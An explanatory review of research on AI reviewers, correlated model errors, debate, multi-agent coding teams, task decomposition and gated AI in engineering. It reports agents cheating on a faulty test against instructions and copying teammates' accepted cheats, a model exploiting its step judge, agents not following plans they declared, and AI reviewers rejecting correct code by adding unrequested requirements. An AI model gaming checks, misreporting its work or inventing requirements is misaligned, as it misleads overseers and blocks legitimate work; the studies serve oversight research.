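*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 models could judge whether short pieces of code that describe digital circuits were correct. The models had the specification for each piece but could not run anything. Each of the 114 circuits had a correct version and a faulty one, and most of the faults were real mistakes by AI code generators.

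Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions. They differed much more in how many correct versions they rejected, from 2% to 59%. Some models misapplied rules of the circuit language, and others added requirements that were not in the specification, such as a particular way of resetting the circuit.

GPT-4.1 accepted 47 of the correct versions and 2 of the faulty ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a circuit is correct by 23.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 112 correct versions and 4 faulty ones, a factor of 28. Approval from either model is about equally informative, although these factors depend on the few faulty versions that each model accepted. The models differ in practice because GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct versions. An agent that revises its code until such a reviewer approves will often change code that was already right.

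Part of the problem was that the models by default gave a verdict before a reason, and in 15 cases a model's explanation contradicted its own verdict. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the circuit before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Asking the same model several times did not help. Mahmud took five answers per circuit from each of three models, and for 93% to 94% of the circuits all five verdicts were the same.

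An AI checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but identified the actual fault in only 41%. Anyone who followed its advice on the other circuits it flagged could have repaired the wrong thing.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If one model keeps making the same mistake, the obvious remedy is to ask a different one. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same faults, they still miss 10% together, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

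share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors. With both miss rates at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models to measure how often two models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the questions had four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even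 when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The paper's measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

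Shared ignorance may be only part of the explanation. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models may choose the same one. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share an error. Faulty answer keys could matter more as models improve, because faulty questions make up more of the answers still marked wrong.

Similar errors also distort judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). For all nine judges they tested, similarity to the judge raised a model's score even after they controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge overrates weaker models because it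 passes wrong answers it would have given itself, and underrates stronger models because it fails correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Larger panels bring less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

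9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The number would stay below 2.6 however many similar judges joined. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three sets of questions. The reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, but Kohli estimates that the difficulty of the questions explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

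A vote also can't choose a correct answer that no model has given. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that all of them got wrong. No vote among them could therefore score above 94.8%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected share was only about 2%. The same limit applies when models vote on each small step of a long task instead of on the final answer.

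Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing a model with a less similar one can fail to reduce shared errors if the second model makes more mistakes.

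### Critics that list faults

When several AI models critique the same work, a person can look at every fault that any of them reports, whereas a vote would discard a fault that only one model notices. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once.

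The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures. Based on their individual scores, the systems would almost certainly have found all 100 errors between them if their misses had been independent.

Pooling also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and someone would have to decide which were right. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which trained AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people working without help. The critics also invented bugs, but people working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

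Evidence from everyday use is less favourable. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from public projects with AI-written code. Among those that had received comments but no formal decision, maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by code review agents, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. They closed 34.9% of the agent-reviewed group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the group reviewed by people.

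This does not show that the agents' reviews caused the failures, because people may not have bothered to review changes they didn't want. Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the agents' comments for words that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. In 60% of the pull requests that maintainers had closed after an agent-only review, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words. The researchers did not search the comments on merged pull requests, so it is unclear whether noisy comments made rejection more likely. They cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but on 0.9% to 19.2% of agents' comments, depending on the agent.

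### People with AI help, people alone and AI alone

Two 2026 experiments compared people alone, AI alone and people helped by AI, although the AI suggested answers or divided up the task rather than listing faults. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) focused on questions that GPT-5-mini answered with low confidence. People alone got 28.4% right, the model alone 37.7%, and people who saw the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not become significantly better at questions the model got wrong.

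Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions about supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or a model is being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three people. The figure for Gemini alone in this table is calculated from their other results.

| | Right overall | Right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
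| People alone | 62.5% | 36% to 37% |
| Claude Sonnet alone | 65.3% | – |
| People shown Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini alone | 63.4% | – |
| People given subtasks by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with AI help corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. That is a bad result if the person is there to catch those mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the help. They also calculate that accuracy would have been 78.0% if the right answer had been chosen whenever either Sonnet or the unaided people had it. None of their methods for deciding whose answer to trust came close to that on average.

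AI assistance can work better when people can easily confirm what the AI tells them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether court filings meet legal requirements, such as a correct address for the debtor. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Reviewers can check many of these requirements by looking up facts in the documents, which may be why the assistant did not mislead them.

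### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. A judge who could not find a flaw alone might still recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. In those experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but the benefit was inconsistent when the judge had the same information.

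Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two answers. Questioning a single model that argued for one side did not improve accuracy. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

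Results were mixed when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a reason for such differences. In their version, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges the answer. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the judge's false-acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. The critic had no effect in the other two combinations, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

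Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, so longer debates may not be worth running on problems like these. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company has been documented using debate or similar supervision methods in production.

### Agents that work in teams

Checking can also fail when several agents share a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many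 missed cases to accept.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with two other models the difference was 5 points or less.

Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for most of the difference. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change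 any file, and to have the manager write a shared safety document before dividing up the work.

The size of the problem was hard to predict. On a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The three behaviours also explained less of the difference on this task.

A checker's verdicts can also influence later work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they were free to submit correct code anyway or report the test. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had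 been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats was only a partial solution. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record (34%) went on to cheat. One explanation is that the record showed them code that passed a test that was impossible to pass without cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. But once the record listed a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

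Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting. In all these experiments, the incentive to cheat came from a test that rejected correct code. Repairing the test would have removed that incentive, and keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record would at least have stopped agents from copying them.

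### When an AI checker earns trust

A checker deserves more trust if it has information the generator lacked, such as the user's original request, measurements from a similar product, or a view of the whole system when the generator saw only one part. A person's judgement is often more independent than a second model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 for people paired with a model. That is another reason to ask people for their own answer first.

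Tools such as simulators and tests can settle questions that reading leaves open. Mahmud used simulation to establish which circuits were faulty, and a reviewer with the same simulator could have tested its objections before rejecting correct code. OpenAI's agents were able to run the tests when they audited SWE-Bench Pro. In *Following Dragons* (2026), a language model marked places where a program's assumptions might fail, and a fuzzer used these marks to search for inputs that caused a crash. This exposed 24 bugs, including 9 that marks written by people had not exposed. A bad mark may waste computing time, but it cannot make the program crash on an input that the program handles correctly.

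Someone still has to interpret what the tools return. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments in which agents often diagnosed faults from code and logs, while a person caught results that made no physical or scientific sense.

Finally, a checker needs calibration against known answers, and Kim and colleagues, like Han, recommend doing this separately for each generator. Planted faults are a poor substitute for the generator's real mistakes. On the same 42 circuits, Mahmud's 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. If a team uses two checkers, it should give both the same faulty outputs and count how many get past both, because that number cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates.

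Whether the checker improves the final result is also worth testing. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found that a critic can make an automated search for machine-learning models worse, particularly if the critic's errors consistently push in one direction. The paper recommends running the same search without the critic, on the same budget, before relying on the critic.

A team without known answers can still look for contradictions in what the models accept. If two models each accept both "iron is denser than water" and "iron is less dense than water", they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of statements to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The true rate may be much higher, because two models can accept the same false statement and reject its opposite without contradicting themselves.

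## Does splitting a task into small steps make the result more reliable?

Suppose an AI system works through 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any single error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance as 90.4% for 10 steps and 36.6% for 100. This is usually called compounding error.

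Some measurements fit this simple picture. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that when models follow a supplied algorithm for many steps, their accuracy falls as it would if small random errors were accumulating. But errors in practical work are often related. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives an example from sales tax, where misclassifying a product can also lead to the wrong rate and exemptions. If five steps are each right 90% of the time, 59% of results are correct when the errors are independent, and 90% are correct when all the errors fall on the same tenth of cases. Passing work between agents can also introduce new errors and push the result below 59%.

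Splitting a process into pieces helps only when each piece is a subtask with its own inputs, output and acceptance rule, because then only the pieces that fail have to be redone. If the 1,000-step process had a perfect check only at the very end, the system would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to get one that passed, or about 23 million steps. With a perfect check after every step, it would need about 1,010 steps.

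An imperfect check helps much less. The example verifier from earlier passes 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If it checks every step and the system redoes each rejected step until it passes, about one in 471 accepted steps is still wrong. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to about 12%.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that gets its check from repetition. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

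1. It gives a language model the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and requests one move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (word pieces) or departs from the required format.
3. It counts each remaining reply as a vote and keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to a new model call, which sees none of the earlier reasoning.

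If each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, the odds that the winner is right are (p/(1 − p))^k. The reason is that right and wrong votes cancel in pairs until only the lead is left. At 99% per vote, the odds are 99 to 1 for a lead of one, and each further vote of lead multiplies them by 99. For a process of s steps, the chance that every step is right is

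[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Requiring a larger lead increases reliability much faster than it increases the number of votes. At this accuracy, a lead of three takes about 3.1 votes per step on average, and a lead of four takes about 4.1.

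The formula also shows why the subtasks have to be so small. A vote on a block of 100 moves counts as right only if all 100 moves are right, so most votes are useless. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that when each call covers m moves instead of one, the cost per move of a usable vote rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. At 99% per move, the cost is about 2.7 times as high for blocks of 100 and about 23,000 times as high for blocks of 1,000.

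They ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. A lead of three was enough because only about one in 1,000 short replies was wrong.

The researchers supplied much of what made this possible. They chose a puzzle with a known solution, defined a step as one move, and specified the format of each reply. The prompt also contained the whole strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move of another disk. A program of a few lines could follow the same rules. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to measure whether models can carry out instructions reliably, separately from whether they can devise a strategy. The known solution also let them measure the error rate on sample moves and choose k before paying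 for the full run.

### Steps that the vote gets wrong

The formula assumes that each vote is an independent attempt with the same chance of being right. Suppose instead that on one step in 10,000, the model gives a wrong answer at every attempt. A 1,000-step task would have a 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, chance of containing no such step, so no number of votes could raise the success rate above that. A task of 1,048,575 steps would contain about 105 such steps, and the chance of it containing none is practically zero.

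MAKER came closest to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The correct move was to shift disk 2, but some replies moved disk 13 because the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. That put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is illegal. A short program that checked moves against the rules would have rejected this one at once, whereas a vote only measures how often the model gives the same answer.

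Discarding suspect replies helped with such cases. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average much, but they clustered on particular steps. When Meyerson and colleagues kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which voting fails after far fewer steps. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, they told the models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. They used the same voting rule but did not discard suspect replies. The model o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On such moves, more votes make an error more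 likely. If 60% of votes go to the same wrong answer, it wins 77% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead and 98% when it needs a ten-vote lead.

With one move per call, o4-mini could not get past 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves. Pushkin and Abbé extended this to 13 pieces, or 195 moves, by making the subtasks larger where the votes disagreed. In these larger subtasks, the model predicted eight moves ahead from several nearby positions, and sometimes a contradiction showed that a move was wrong. If the initial votes all agree, the method accepts the move without looking ahead, even if the move is wrong.

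The models mostly failed on different moves, so mixing them might help more with this puzzle than it did with panels of judges, where models often made the same mistakes.

### Checking the steps or checking the answer

The idea of dividing thought into small pieces is older than these systems. Ought, a research non-profit, studied whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together, which it called "factored cognition". In an experiment it described in 2020, each participant judged one step of a short argument for a claim about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group identified some of the invalid arguments, but people disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

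OpenAI tried a similar division with models in 2021. Its system summarised a book section by section, then summarised the summaries until one remained, so a person could judge each summary without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries matched the average quality of human ones. Many read like a list of events, as one might expect, since no part of the system processed the full text of the book.

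Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared verifiers that learn from judgements on each step with verifiers that learn only from final answers. The two approaches gave similar rates of wrong final answers on school mathematics problems, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps, or feedback from a model trained to imitate it. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.4% of those from their best system had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

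*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), made the best-known case for checking steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as good, bad or neutral, and a verifier learned from the labels. For each problem in the set now called MATH-500, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and a verifier chose one.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
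|---|---|
| Verifier trained on individual steps | 78.2% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the data could explain part of the gap. In a smaller experiment with matched data, the verifier trained on steps also did better.

Training on final results alone has since worked much better than these scores suggested. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for a correct final result and the right format, but not for the steps in between. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and it solved 95.9% of MATH-500 with a single attempt per problem. R1-Zero started from a much stronger model than OpenAI had in 2023, so the scores are not a direct comparison of the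 two methods. But they show that a model can learn long chains of reasoning without anyone grading each step.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps and gave up. It was hard to define a step and hard to judge automatically whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the judge. Checking only the final result avoids these problems where a reliable check exists, but it can pass faulty reasoning, as in the 16/64 example. It is also of little use for designing a bridge that must stand for 50 years, because no one can check that result until the 50 years have passed.

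### Plans that agents write but do not follow

Most work does not come with a list of steps. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares lists written by people with lists written by models. People can build in checks for known weaknesses, but a fixed list does not adapt to each case. Models can adapt the list but may leave out necessary steps or add irrelevant ones. Meyerson and colleagues ran a small test of automatic splitting, in which agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

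An agent may also write a sensible plan and then not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then work in the usual way, choosing each action in response to the last result. A script counted a plan as followed if the steps it could score occurred in the planned order, even if other actions came in between. On three of four benchmarks, agents followed 12% to 45% of their plans, depending on the model. On the fourth, which used website tasks, they followed 42% to 68%.

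Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. The exact rates are uncertain, because the script that measured them agreed only weakly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as weakly. But the drop is large enough that it is probably real.

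A reviewer who approves an agent's plan may be approving something the agent will not do. One remedy is to have a program control the steps so that the agent cannot skip them. The best such arrangement raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

Sticking to a plan does not account for all of this gain. The 92% came from a setup that carried out several plans and kept the most promising result, so it had more attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent scored 37% when held to a plan it could not revise and 38% with no plan. The 44% came from a coordinator that split the task into subgoals, assigned them to separate workers and combined their results. On ALFWorld, a model judge's ratings of the plans had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded.

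### One agent or several on real software

Developers can now let a main agent pass parts of a job to subagents, each with its own conversation. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this on whole programs and libraries that agents had to build from scratch. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of requirements that affect the same code, and compared an agent that implemented both with one that had to give each to a subagent. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took changes that span two or three repositories (separately stored bodies of code) and compared one run across all the repositories with a separate run for each.

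| Task | One agent | Divided work | Relative cost of dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a library, GPT-5.6 Sol (tests passed) | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| Rebuild a program, GPT-5.6 Sol (tests passed) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |
| Rebuild a program, GPT-6.1 Sol (tests passed) | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 |
| Meet two requirements that compete for the same code | 62% | 58% | 1.6 |
| Meet two requirements that must fit together | 86% | 77% | 1.2 |
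| Fix a bug across repositories | 34% | 45% | 3.1 (both kinds of change) |
| Add a feature across repositories | 43% | 32% | 3.1 (both kinds of change) |

Many of these differences are small compared with the noise. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two runs of the same arrangement on the same program differed by about 7 points on average. One program accounts for more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol. The bug-fix result compares 13 successes with 10, out of 29. No row shows a large gain in reliability, and all show a higher cost.

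Splitting a task does most harm when one part depends on information available only from the whole. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent that saw only one of two Ansible repositories guessed wrongly how the other worked and wrote incompatible code, while an agent that saw both used one as a guide to the other. This may be why separate runs did worse on features, which often require the same new behaviour in several repositories.

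The losses were much larger when Mediratta and colleagues gave each requirement to a separate agent that did not know the other existed. Success fell to 16% for competing requirements and 57% for those that had to fit together. It rose to only about 20% and 63% when the agents could exchange messages, and to 54% and 77% when they worked one after the other, so that the second could see the first one's code. Across all the arrangements with agents working in parallel, 58% of the failures on competing requirements were cases where each half passed its own tests but no way of combining them passed both sets. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple merging fails.

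*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar loss with older models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent writing both features. The agents sent vague or late messages and sometimes broke their promises to each other.

When splitting a task helps, it is often because the subagents do something a single agent could also do. On 16 hard programs, subagents added 8.8 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Telling a single agent, in one extra sentence, to study how the original program behaved and check its own version against it added 6.7 points at a fraction of the cost. Subagents added only 2.8 points to the score of GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a narrower job mainly prevents omissions. Separate runs fixed 60% of the failed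 repositories that the joint run had left untouched, but only 9% of those it had already tried to change.

Clearing an agent's conversation history can also help. In runs of many hours, Lyu and colleagues compared an agent that kept one long conversation with one that cleared its conversation every three hours and continued from the same code. The second agent made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons. In one case, the agent with the long history spent that hour on the only open item in its notes, while the other tested the program broadly and found other faults. MAKER goes further, starting afresh at every move.

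*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. One model playing all the roles of a multi-agent workflow in a single conversation matched or slightly beat the separate agents, and cost less. The advantage of several agents is clearer when they share what they learn. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), four agents running Gemini 3 Flash recorded findings and dead ends where the others could read them. They solved 66% of SWE-bench Verified, against 55% for the best of the other systems tested with the same model.

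The difficulty of the task also matters. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a single agent was more accurate and cheaper than a workflow of several agents on ordinary benchmark tasks. On harder tasks made by combining these, with the same amount of computation for both arrangements, the single agent's accuracy dropped sharply and the workflow did better.

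## How can an engineering project be divided so that every part has its own check?

Engineers divided large projects into separately checked parts long before AI. A car maker may buy brakes from one supplier and steering from another, and each supplier tests its own product before anyone assembles the car. The usual plan for such work is the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. The left side runs down from what users need to the design of single components. The components are built at the bottom, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger assemblies.

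The table uses an invented project, traffic lights that help late buses, to show the main levels in *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*. That paper describes the method as applied to transport technology.

| Level | What engineers write on the way down | What they check on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs | Late buses should lose less time at traffic lights | Do buses in daily service lose less time? |
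| System requirements | The light stays green up to 10 seconds longer for a late bus | Does the whole system do this at a real junction? |
| High-level design | The bus sends its position and delay, and the junction decides | Do the bus radio and the junction's computer work together? |
| Detailed design | The junction's program handles a message within 0.1 seconds | Does the program do this on a test bench? |

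At each level of the project, engineers check the work against the requirements they wrote for that level. According to *Verification*, a chapter of a systems engineering textbook, engineers must record how they will verify each requirement when they assign it to a part. A requirement they cannot verify is not legitimate.

Engineers also have to define the interfaces, which are agreements about what passes between parts, such as a message's format, units and timing. Each team can then work on its part without knowing the internal details of the others. The US Federal Highway Administration lists the absence of new interfaces between systems as one of the features that make a project low-risk.

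The weakness of this plan is that engineers test the parts together late in the project. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, point out that engineers write each supplier's requirement by hand, so they find missing functions only when they combine the parts. They expect AI to make this worse. An AI agent builds exactly what its prompt describes, without the project knowledge that human engineers pick up in design reviews. It can also deliver components faster than an integration team can investigate them.

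### One record for each subtask

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, starts by dividing the work until a single way of using and checking AI suits each subtask. A technical report, for example, becomes two subtasks, because a program can compare its numbers with their sources but an engineer has to judge whether it is complete and clear. Each subtask then gets a record with:

- the requirement, and an approved specification if there is one;
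- the part AI plays, and the rule for accepting the result;
- the fallback if the rule rejects an AI output, such as another attempt or manual work;
- the evidence that the rule can be relied on;
- what acceptance guarantees.

Tan assigns every subtask to one of five arrangements, which offer different kinds of guarantee.

| Arrangement | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | Every accepted output meets the specification, provided the gate is sound |
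| Statistical gate | With a stated confidence, errors among accepted outputs stay below a limit, and the gate accepts at least a stated share |
| Human judgement | An authorised person produced or accepted the result, and the record identifies what AI contributed |
| Established tool | A tool with evidence behind it produced the result, within the conditions it is meant for |
| No AI | Nothing made by AI entered the result |

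To choose between them, the project team asks these questions in order and stops at the first that settles the matter:

1. Does an established tool already do the job, with nothing worthwhile for AI to add? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute something useful, and do the rules permit it? If not, use no AI.
3. May an AI output become the finished result? If not, AI can only advise, and a person produces the result.
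4. Is there an approved specification and a working program that checks outputs against it? If so, use a deterministic gate.
5. Is there an approved specification and a gate calibrated on many similar cases? If so, use a statistical gate.
6. Otherwise, AI may write a draft, and an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it.

Only checks that exist count in steps 4 and 5. A team that could write a checking program but hasn't can record it as a goal, but a person has to decide until the program exists. The answers to the first three questions are judgements, so two competent teams could divide the same project differently.

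A statistical gate takes the most preparation. It needs a steady supply of similar cases, so it cannot work for a one-off design. It also needs enough trusted labels to support its error limit, which can mean hundreds or thousands. The guarantee applies to only one version of the AI model, so a major update requires a new calibration.

The guarantee for human judgement establishes who made a decision and on what evidence, but not whether the decision was right. A person who approves a faulty draft without reading it properly still meets the formal requirements.

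Tan also works out when a gated AI does better than the process it replaces. Let a be the share of cases in which the gate accepts the AI's output, e the share of those outputs that fail the requirement, and q the share of the same cases that the old process would have got wrong. If the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the old process did, the share of correct results changes by

a(q − e)

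For example, suppose the gate accepts 80% of outputs and 2% of those are wrong. If the old process would have failed on 5% of the same cases, the share of correct results rises by 2.4 percentage points. But a gate may accept mostly easy cases. If the old process would have failed on only 1% of them, the share falls by 0.8 points, even if the old process did much worse overall. A company that compares the AI's errors with its old average error rate can therefore see an improvement where there is none. The assumption about the fallback may also fail, since seeing a rejected AI design may influence the engineer who redoes the work.

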